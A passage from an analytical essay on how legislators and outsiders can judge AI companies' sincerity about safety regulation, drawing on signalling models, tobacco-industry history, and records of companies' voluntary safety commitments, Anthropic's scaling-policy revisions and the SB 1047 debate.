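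An AI company might also support a safety law to protect itself from lawsuits, if courts treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care. Tobacco companies had long considered legal liability when deciding what to admit. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* recounts that they denied nicotine addiction through the 1980s, because they could hardly defend smoking as a free choice if smokers were addicted. Philip Morris made a partial admission in 1997, after heavy legal losses. The following year, it and three other companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years, and Philip Morris's leaders came to see a fuller admission as useful. One way to test an AI company's motive is to ask whether it would still support a safety law that said compliance was no defence and victims could sue.

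A company can safely support a bill that it expects to fail. If a bill would cost it 20 but has only a 5% chance of passing, the expected cost is 1. An endorsement that earned goodwill worth 3 would leave the company better off by 2. If the bill's chances rose to 50%, the expected cost would be 10, and the goodwill would no longer cover it. Outsiders should therefore watch whether the company still supports the bill as the vote approaches. This example assumes that the endorsement doesn't change the bill's chances. If the company is influential enough to raise them, endorsing the bill is riskier and is stronger evidence of commitment.

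Observers should also watch the organisations that a company funds. *Hiding in the Shadows* describes how Philip Morris used trade associations and other businesses to oppose Massachusetts rules on disclosing cigarette ingredients, which made the opposition look local and broad. An AI company could similarly endorse a bill in its own name while funding a trade association that tries to defeat it.

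Delaying a product can also serve a firm's own interests. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that a firm may wait to learn from its rivals' experiments without taking the risk itself. A firm can also delay a public release while continuing to improve the model internally. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI research with a lag between when a firm develops a capability internally and when others can observe it.

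Researchers can describe the tobacco companies' motives with some confidence because lawsuits made millions of pages of internal documents public. Outsiders have no comparable archive for AI companies, so they mostly have to judge a company by how it responds as a bill's terms and chances of passing change. A patient, opportunistic company that knows this may respond as a committed one would.

### When self-interest favours a good rule

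A company can sincerely support a rule out of self-interest, and the rule can still be good. A company that would profit from compulsory audits may really want them, and the audits may still catch dangerous models. *Law Proofing the Future* treats industry with suspicion but denies that all regulation is futile or malign. A legislator deciding how to vote should therefore look mainly at what the bill would do. The company's motive matters when she uses its support to predict how it will behave after the rule stops being profitable.

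Companies may even want regulation because they are racing one another. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms join the race, each puts a larger share into speed. Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. A catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt a firm even if it had dropped out, so it may as well stay in and try to win. Bueno de Mesquita explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that such firms might support common rules because these would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

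This would explain why some executives warn about AI while investing billions in it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that executives and researchers increasingly believed they could not safely slow the race alone, and were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint.

Economists disagree about how much a single company could slow the AI race by holding back. In an illustrative model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that three racing companies get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months. A common rule on the share of resources that each devotes to research would stretch this to 69 months. If only one company holds back, the race does not slow down, because the others still gain as much from speeding up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find instead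 that if one firm can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too. A company that says it cannot slow down alone therefore has a good excuse if Gan is right, but a weaker one if Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are. Both results are theoretical, so neither settles how actual companies would react.

Wanting a common rule is also different from being willing to obey it. Suppose a company earns 6 if every company obeys a safety rule, 2 if they all race, 10 if it races while the others obey, and 0 if it obeys while the others race. It sincerely wants the rule, because 6 is better than 2. But once the others are obeying, it would rather cheat, because 10 is better than 6. Legislators can learn more from whether it supports inspections and penalties strong enough to stop its own cheating. They can also learn from the position it takes while it leads the race, since a company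 that has fallen behind gains from any rule that slows the leader.

### What silence and opposition mean

A committed company can have good reasons not to endorse a strict bill, and an opportunist can give the same reasons. The bill might be so badly drafted that it forbids harmless releases and permits dangerous ones. Or the company might think it can improve the text more by talking to legislators privately than by taking a public position.

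The company's counterproposal is more informative. In the earlier example, 150 committed companies and 665 opportunists failed to endorse the strict bill. Suppose 60 of those committed companies and 35 of those opportunists publish an equally strict alternative. A company that publishes one then has a 63% chance of being committed. But a company that offers its alternative just before the vote may only want to delay the vote.

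Public opposition can also hide private acceptance. In 1999, tobacco companies were fighting the US Food and Drug Administration over its authority to regulate them. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute* found that they were also preparing internally for regulation. A Philip Morris presentation called it "desirable to work with regulators" on some scientific questions. Philip Morris also saw a chance to influence the science behind the rules, so its willingness to cooperate did not make it committed to regulation. Still, a company's public position can be a poor guide to what it expects or could accept.

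Yoder gives a historical example of how hard it is to interpret uncooperative behaviour. In the late 19th century, the United States quarrelled with Britain over the Western Hemisphere and protected its industries with tariffs, while Britain upheld an open trading system. The British could not easily tell whether the Americans opposed that system or were simply leaving Britain to maintain it. The regional disputes were also a poor guide, because they concerned matters much more important to the United States than to Britain. Once these were settled in America's favour, the two countries' remaining aims proved largely compatible. An AI company might likewise fight a copyright law fiercely, or leave a richer rival to fund safety research, and still be willing to accept strict safety rules.

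### When power or aims change

Outsiders might judge a company correctly today and still be wrong about what it will do in five years. Patell and Guest describe two reasons for this in relations between states. A power shift leaves the old penalty too small, and a type shift changes the sender's aims or leadership after it has sent the signal. Their work concerns the United States and its adversaries, so applying it to companies is an inference.

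In their model, a state is about to acquire AI that would let it dominate a rival, and the rival must decide whether to attack first. Suppose a war would cost the state 10. An aggressive state would gain 30 from dominating the rival, while a restrained one would gain nothing. The state can try to reassure the rival by paying a sunk cost. The restrained state will pay up to 10, which is what it saves by avoiding war. The aggressive state will pay up to 40, because it saves the same 10 and later gains 30 from dominating the rival. The aggressive state would therefore match any payment the restrained one is willing to make, so the rival can't tell from the payment which kind of state it faces.

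The same arithmetic applies to AI companies if strict supervision would cost any of them 10 and an opportunist that escaped it could gain 30 from an unsafe release. A huge donation to safety research would then not prove commitment, and the companies with the worst intentions might have the most reason to make one. Outside inspections could still work as a signal, because they may cost committed companies and opportunists different amounts.

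Another solution is a penalty for breaking the promise. If the penalty is at least 30, even the aggressive state will keep its promise. Both types make the promise, so the rival doesn't find out which type it faces, but it no longer needs to know. This works only until a power shift raises the gain from domination above the penalty.

A signal that the rival fully believes may still not reassure it, because the state's type may shift later. Suppose the rival would lose 10 from war and 100 from being dominated. Even if it is certain that the state is restrained today, it should attack if there is more than a 10% chance that the state will become aggressive. Patell and Guest add that a state's aims may be most likely to change as domination comes within reach, and that officials' past behaviour is weak evidence because none of them has held such power. AI company directors have not held such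 power either, so their past behaviour is also weak evidence.

A legislator might face a similar choice between trusting a company and passing a strict law. Suppose the law would do the public 10 units of harm by delaying products, and misplaced trust would do 100. Trust is then the better choice only while the risk that it is misplaced stays below 10%. If a committed company has a 5% chance each year of turning into an opportunist, that risk is just under 10% after two years and about 14% after three, so the legislator can rely on the original signal for two years but not three. Patell and Guest suggest that continuing diplomacy can help between states because it provides fresh evidence about their aims. Annual inspections could provide the same kind of evidence about a company, which a single dramatic gesture could not.

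Patell and Guest allow that reassurance can work. If rivals doubt that domination is possible, or that the United States would want it, a modest signal may be enough to keep them from attacking. Similarly, legislators who are only slightly worried about a company may need only modest evidence.

Yoder explains why a country's cooperation is especially hard to interpret while it is gaining power. A weak country has to cooperate with stronger ones whatever its aims, and a hostile one has good reason to wait until it is strong before challenging them. In the early 2000s, China largely cooperated with US-led institutions, but American observers could not tell whether this reflected its long-term aims, because a hostile China would also have avoided provoking opposition to its economic rise. Similarly, an AI company that needs officials' goodwill may cooperate with them now and stop once it no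 longer needs that goodwill.

Yoder suggests two responses for the stronger country. It can contain the rising country to a limited extent regardless of how that country behaves, so a hostile country gains less by pretending to be friendly. Or it can withdraw from one region, which gives a hostile country less reason to hide its aims. Legislators could adapt the first idea by inspecting every AI company equally, whatever it said about regulation. They could adapt the second by giving companies more freedom in one low-risk area and watching how they used it.

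### Why warnings can look manipulative

When a company warns about the dangers of AI, its rivals have reason to suspect exaggeration, because the company may gain ground if they believe the warning and slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) examines two competing companies, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each must decide whether to begin a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. Because both fear losing their position in the race, they wait for too high a level of risk before acting. Even a compelling warning may then fail to make them act together, which the paper calls a hysteresis trap.

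A company can also undermine its own warning by showing only the most alarming evidence. Suppose a harmless model has a 10% chance of failing each safety test, independently of the others. If a company runs three tests and the model fails all of them, that is alarming, because a harmless model would do so only one time in a thousand. If the company instead runs 20 tests and reports only the three that the model failed, the evidence is much weaker, because a harmless model would fail at least three about 32% of the time. A rival that doesn't know how many tests the company ran can't tell these cases apart. The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when rivals can almost verify the evidence themselves.

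*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a limited disaster would probably not stop the race to AGI by itself. Companies would expect AI to do more damage than they had thought, but each would still fear ending up with almost nothing if a rival built AGI first. A disaster could change their behaviour if it led governments to change the incentives, for instance by making companies liable for the harm they cause. The argument assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, which is hard to check before AGI exists. If the argument is right, a company that keeps racing after a disaster may still believe its own warnings about AI.

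### Are promises the right thing to assess?

In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) doubts that explicit commitments can show ethical intent on their own. Rosenstock uses "signal" more broadly than economists usually do, to mean anything observable about a company that helps others predict its behaviour, including what it leaves unsaid. A promise is informative only if companies that make it reliably behave differently from those that don't.

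Rosenstock starts from a simple game in which one player sees whether a coin has landed heads or tails and sends one of two initially meaningless messages. The other player guesses the result, and both win if the guess is right. After enough rounds, they settle on what each message means. In the same way, the meaning of "we support safety regulation" depends on what the companies that say it later do. If many of them fight every serious bill, listeners will come to learn little from the phrase, even when a committed company uses it.

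Rosenstock warns against treating every misleading signal as deliberate deception. A company may not have intended to communicate anything, or its audience may have misunderstood. Competition can also spread empty signals without anyone planning it. Companies that spend little to win trust tend to do well and others copy them, while more expensive signals might put a company out of business.

This suggests that outsiders should concentrate on evidence that is hard to produce without the behaviour they care about. Any company can promise to admit auditors, but producing an independent auditor's full report is much harder without having admitted one. Such evidence can become less reliable once companies know that outsiders rely on it, because they can choose an easy audit or prepare only for the questions they expect. Outsiders also have only a few AI companies to observe and a short record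 of promises that have come due, whereas the players in the coin game have many rounds to learn what a message means.

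## Have AI companies kept their earlier safety promises?

Since 2023, AI companies have promised to test their models before release, publish safety plans, set aside computing power for safety research and stop training any model they could not make safe. Enough of these promises have come due to check whether the companies kept them. What happened to the companies that fell short also matters, because a public promise constrains a company only if it would lose more than it gains by breaking it. If a company broke one promise and lost nothing, legislators have little reason to think that fear of embarrassment will make it keep the next.

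A company can fall short of a safety promise in several ways that look alike from outside. It may do nothing, do the work without publishing evidence, finish late, or change the promise before it is due. Much of the argument over whether companies have kept their promises is about which of these happened.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The commitments were to apply until regulation covered the same issues. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. xAI did not sign. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies complied.

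Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, carried out the first comprehensive check. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to employees who need it. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator, so leaks and press reports did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest with their co-authors.

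The 16 signatories scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The table shows this average and the results for four of the signatories.

| Commitment | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and safety tests | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% | 64% |
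| Research risks to society, including privacy and child safety | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 53% |
| Have insiders and outsiders attack models to find dangers (red-teaming) | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% | 35% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges and educate the public | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% | 35% |
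| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 34% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 17% or 23% |
| All 30 indicators | 83% | 80% | 77% | 67% | 53% |

The last commitment has two averages because the study gives Palantir, a data-analysis company, 0% for it in the text and 100% in the detailed scores.

The study measured what companies disclosed, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Meta may protect its weights well without saying so, and a full account of its defences would help thieves. Still, for each security indicator, at least one company had published evidence, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much risk.

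High scores can also mislead. Fourteen companies got full credit for marking audio and images, many because they made no models that produced either. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for any reasonable step because companies had promised to protect children without specifying how.

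The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, outsiders could learn something about a company from its early signing, even though signing did little to change its conduct. The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it can't show how much signing changed the companies.

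### The Seoul deadline

Unlike the White House commitments, the next large set of promises had a deadline. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the following summit in France.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text of the commitments, which required each company to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not stay below the thresholds. Companies could change their approach later if they publicly explained why. The commitments included no penalty for missing the deadline.

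By the end of the Paris summit in February 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and Naver had published frameworks. xAI had published a draft and promised a final version within three months, but it missed that deadline too and published the final version in August. Ten months after the summit, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still listed no policy from IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, may not have counted every document these companies published.

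The frameworks also differed in content. METR checked whether each one had capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development, all of which the Seoul text calls for. Six of the original 16 signatories had all three: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Amazon and xAI had no conditions for halting development. Naver had neither those conditions nor capability thresholds, and Cohere lacked all three elements.

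The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, had applied a stricter check about a week after the summit and found that most signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise. Meta therefore passes METR's basic check but fails the Midas Project's. Before the summit, OpenAI (2025) published its own account of its progress and said that it remained committed to its promises.

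OpenAI's account also covered promises from the first summit in the series, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Four developers had agreed there to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test models before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet done so. By the end of 2024, however, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements giving the equivalent American institute direct access to their models. Wang and colleagues found no evidence of similar agreements at the other 14 companies they scored.

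### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to find ways to control AI much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. This looked like a costly signal, since the same chips could have trained or run commercial products. But OpenAI published no schedule or usage figures, so only insiders could tell whether the team was getting its share.

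The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests.

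Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. After a group of senators asked in July whether OpenAI would honour the promise, Altman said it would give at least 20% of its computing resources to safety work across the whole company.

His answer changed the promise. Suppose, using invented figures, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and had 500 a year later. The original promise would have required 20 units over four years, all for research on controlling superhuman AI. A fifth of current resources would be 100 units, but these could go to safety work anywhere in the company. That could include filtering harmful answers from ChatGPT, which OpenAI had to do anyway to sell the product. Outsiders didn't know what OpenAI counted as safety work, so they couldn't tell whether the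 new promise was more or less generous than the old one.

The four years run until July 2027, so in principle OpenAI could still supply the original amount. However, after ten months it dissolved the team that was supposed to use it. Leike's account and Fortune's report are the best evidence of what happened in that time, and OpenAI has never published figures that refute them.

### Late and missing safety reports

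AI companies usually publish a report, often called a model card or system card, that describes the safety tests they ran on a new model. The reports let outsiders check whether a company tested for the dangers it had promised to test for. In 2025, three companies released models without one.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published its first model card about three weeks later. It said that the release was experimental and that documentation would come when the model became generally available, but people outside the company were already using it. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them.

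OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and said it would not publish a separate system card because the model was not at the frontier. The original version of its promise to the White House supports this defence, since it covered only models more powerful than any then available. But OpenAI still decides which releases need a report.

xAI released Grok 4 in July, also without a report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it within days. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, answered that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, and xAI published a model card in August, six weeks after the release. If Hendrycks was right, xAI had done the expensive part of the work and delayed the cheap part. Five days after the release, the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so the missing report did not keep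 xAI from winning government business.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the first framework of the kind the Seoul commitments later required. It consisted mostly of if-then rules. For example, if a model became capable of helping someone build a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. If the safeguards fell behind, the company had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

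Anthropic keeps a dated history of the policy that includes the company's own lapses (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. In one area of risk, it had not designed the tests to provide the safety margin mentioned in the policy. Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk. Outsiders would have struggled to discover them, so the disclosure is some evidence of good faith. At the same time, Anthropic doubled the permitted interval between tests to six months, saying that the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

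Two revisions in 2025 relaxed the policy further. In March, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before building models that reached the level below. In May, the same month it first activated its third level of safeguards, it removed sophisticated insiders who might steal a model from the threats that level's security standard had to cover. It argued that the few employees capable of such a theft hardly affected the risks the standard was meant to address. Yet Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

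Version 3.0 withdrew that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which made mostly minor changes, still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or is about to build a model that could replace its own research staff or greatly speed up AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risks are under control, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether it is in either situation.

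Anthropic (2026) explained that the old thresholds were hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it could not make a strong case to them while it was unsure itself.

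Anthropic had also expected governments to do more. It said that by 2026 the US government cared more about competitiveness, and that one company alone might be unable to provide some of the safeguards needed for later models. It cited a RAND report which found that nobody could yet meet the report's highest security standard, designed to stop the most capable state hackers. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It says it could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

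Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and advocated the change, had already responded to this kind of criticism in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He says that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that it had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers made no similar ones. He concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself.

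Replies to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* show how differently people had read such commitments. One commenter quoted an earlier explanation that said developers would delay a model "if needed", and thought it odd to read this as making an exception when rivals did not delay. But the same explanation also warned that voluntary commitments might be too hard to enforce across the industry.

A safety policy should change when the facts do, and Anthropic did learn that its tests were less conclusive than it had hoped. Competition is a weaker excuse, because Anthropic was already competing with OpenAI and Google when it made the promise. Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult. Anthropic says openly that it wanted to restructure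 the policy before reaching the higher levels. An opportunist would abandon a promise just before it became burdensome, but a committed company that discovered it couldn't keep a promise should also say so before others relied on it. The revision therefore does little to show which type Anthropic is, though it does show that the 2023 pledge did not bind the company.

The new policy adds duties that are easier to check. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, submit some of these reports to outside reviewers and report its progress on a list of safety goals. One goal was to build a system that found ways around its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bug-hunting programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished this work in October 2026, almost three months early. Keeping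 this promise counts in Anthropic's favour, though it chose a goal that it thought it could achieve and judged the result itself. The policy is also still changing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, less than five months after version 3.0. Every version allows Anthropic to pause voluntarily, and Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that it later postponed a training run by at least six weeks.

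### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI tied its safeguards to competitors' behavior before Anthropic did. In April 2025, it added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

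Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is vaguer. It says that some safeguards benefit society much less unless the whole field applies them, and that the company's adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt similar protocols. It does not say how many competitors must do so, or what Google DeepMind would announce if they did not.

The three companies' clauses would have different effects if a reckless competitor were about to release a dangerous model. OpenAI would have to keep its safeguards in place until the release, and could then lower them only to a level still above the competitor's. Google DeepMind could argue even before the release that others had not adopted similar protocols. Anthropic would have no duty to delay, because it would be neither clearly ahead nor surrounded by careful rivals. If one company were far ahead of everyone else, only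 Anthropic's policy would explicitly promise a delay because of that lead, while the other two companies would rely on their ordinary rules.

A committed company might want such a clause if it believed that holding back alone would not make anyone safer. But each company decides for itself whether its condition applies, using information about rivals that outsiders may not have. That makes a breach harder to prove and so reduces the penalty for one. One company's use of its clause can also trigger another's. If xAI released a dangerous model with weak safeguards and OpenAI lowered its own in response, Google DeepMind could cite two competitors instead of one as grounds for doing the same.

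In the Seoul commitments, all three companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, with no exception for the behaviour of rivals. They can answer that the text allowed their approaches to evolve as long as they gave reasons, and all three published theirs. It is unclear whether that also allowed them to change the promise itself, and the commitments do not specify who decides.

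### What breaking a promise has cost

The table lists the main cases. It includes revised promises and cases with incomplete evidence as well as clear breaches, because outsiders could have punished companies for any of them.

| Promise | Who noticed a problem, and how soon | Visible consequences |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Journalists asked companies about progress after a year; Wang and colleagues scored them after two | Low scores and public criticism |
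| Testing by the British institute before release | Politico, after about five months | Press criticism; two companies later gave the American institute access |
| Seoul frameworks | The Midas Project, about a week after the summit | Public criticism, but no official penalty |
| OpenAI's 20% of computing power | Leike and Fortune, after ten months | Departures of senior researchers and questions from senators |
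| Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Journalists and researchers, within weeks | A letter from 60 British parliamentarians |
| xAI's report on Grok 4 | Researchers at rival companies, within days | Public criticism; xAI still won a defence contract |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Anthropic announced the change itself | Criticism that continued for months |

The most concrete losses were of staff. OpenAI lost Leike, a prominent researcher, to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Even in his case, the broken promise was only part of the reason he left, since he said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about their priorities for some time.

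Political standing is harder to measure. Eight months after Anthropic revised its policy, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included the revision in a list of reasons to doubt the company. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes a long reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who listed decisions in which the company had given something up. Amodei evidently thought the criticism was worth answering, but his reply does not show that legislators trusted Anthropic less.

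There is no sign that investors pulled out. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion in October 2024, five months after its superalignment team dissolved. Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing by October 2026. But companies growing this fast could lose a lot of business without outsiders noticing. Suppose a company's revenue rises from 100 to 300 in a year, and would have reached 310 if it had kept its promise. Breaking the promise cost it 10, a tenth of its original revenue, but outsiders would see only that revenue tripled.

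The companies' choices also suggest how large a penalty each expected for breaking a promise. Publishing a report on tests that a company has already run takes little money or time. If xAI delayed its report deliberately, it must have expected a very small penalty, unless the report contained something embarrassing. This suggests that penalties for late reports have been small. Larger broken promises are weaker evidence. A fifth of OpenAI's computing power was so valuable that the company might have broken its promise even if it expected to lose hundreds of millions of dollars in goodwill. Anthropic could have lost its place among the leading developers by keeping a pledge to stop training, so it too might have accepted a large penalty. These cases show only that the penalties were not large enough to make the companies keep their promises.

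The penalty also depends on how many people believed the promise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies, said after Anthropic's revision that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had any faith in the policy. If he never trusted it, Anthropic could not lose his trust by changing it. But people's memories of their earlier doubts are unreliable. In a discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter questioned Yudkowsky's claim, citing hindsight bias and selective reporting. Measuring how much trust a company has lost would require surveying employees, customers and legislators about their expectations of it both before and after it breaks a promise.

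Estimates of penalties based on broken promises are probably also too low for promises in general. Companies are most likely to break promises when the penalty is small, and to keep them when breaking them would drive away customers or key staff. For example, all 16 companies in the White House study published information about what their models could do, because buyers want to know.

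## What do positions on actual laws and political spending reveal?

Several AI companies have rewritten their own safety policies, which they cannot do with a law. Outsiders should therefore learn more about which rules a company would accept from how it acts while legislators are drafting a law than from its promises.

In 2023, AI companies asked for regulation, some of it strict. Sam Altman told a Senate committee in May that a new agency should license the most capable models. In July, Dario Amodei asked senators to require tests and audits during training and to make models meet certain standards before release. *Lab Statements on AI Governance*, by Wei, Moulange and colleagues, collects such statements from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. All three companies supported, or seemed open to, independent evaluation of models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic also favoured licensing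 or registering developers, and only OpenAI favoured limiting the computing power used for new models. The search took nine hours, so it may have missed some statements.

None of these proposals was close to a vote, so the companies gave up nothing by supporting them. The companies' message also changed with the government. In March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office, Axios (2025) reported that the leading companies had moved from asking for regulation to explaining which policies would help them grow and beat China.

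### California's SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have turned several of these ideas into legal duties. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to develop. According to TelecomLive's *Anthropic says California AI bill's benefits likely outweigh costs*, developers would have had to test these models for safety, be able to turn them off, write a safety and security protocol, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm.

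Three of the largest companies objected. Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, ThePrint reported, and Meta warned that the bill would make California a worse place to develop AI. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill created legal uncertainty.

Elon Musk, xAI's founder, endorsed SB 1047, and the blog Astral Codex Ten counts xAI among the bill's supporters, though its account of the campaign comes from anonymous supporters of the bill. xAI may have had a selfish motive, because it was younger than its main rivals and could gain from any rule that slowed the leaders. The endorsement also predicted xAI's conduct poorly. The bill would have made safety plans compulsory, but a year later xAI missed its own deadlines for publishing one and released Grok 4 without a safety report.

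Anthropic initially told legislators it would support the bill if they amended it. The table shows its main objections and the legislature's response to each, as Anthropic (2024) described them in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom.

| Anthropic's objection | What the legislature did |
|---|---|
| A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would issue prescriptive safety guidance | Removed the agency, but gave some of its powers, including binding requirements for auditors, to an existing one |
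| The state could punish companies before any harm occurred | Narrowed this power, but still let the Attorney General seek a court order before harm occurred |
| Cloud providers would have to identify their customers | No change |
| Companies would have too little time to report incidents | No change |
| Protections for whistleblowers were too broad | No change |

In the letter he signed on August 21, Amodei wrote that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was not certain of this. He added that companies like his could probably comply. He welcomed the duty to adopt a safety plan and be honest about it, because nothing prevented companies from misleading the public about their tests. He also approved of linking a company's liability for a disaster to the quality of its plan. But he never asked Newsom to sign the bill. Astral Codex Ten treats the letter as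 support, while some critics of Anthropic do not.

Anthropic's defenders think it improved a flawed bill. Amodei argued that nobody yet knew which safety measures worked best, so detailed official rules might require the wrong ones. He thought it better to let companies choose their measures and hold them liable if those measures failed. The amended bill still included compulsory plans, audits and liability. Anthropic told the governor that it could accept these provisions, while its larger rivals were opposing the bill. Defenders also argue that the original version had little chance of becoming law.

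Critics think Anthropic used its reputation for caution to weaken the bill. Liability after a catastrophe comes too late for the victims, and a company that caused one might be unable to pay. Only a year earlier, Amodei had asked for standards that models must meet before release. The rule on identifying cloud customers would have affected Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, more than Anthropic. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, called the proposed amendments a cynical procedural move because they would have given more committees a chance to stop the bill. Anthropic withheld a clear endorsement even after legislators met its central demand.

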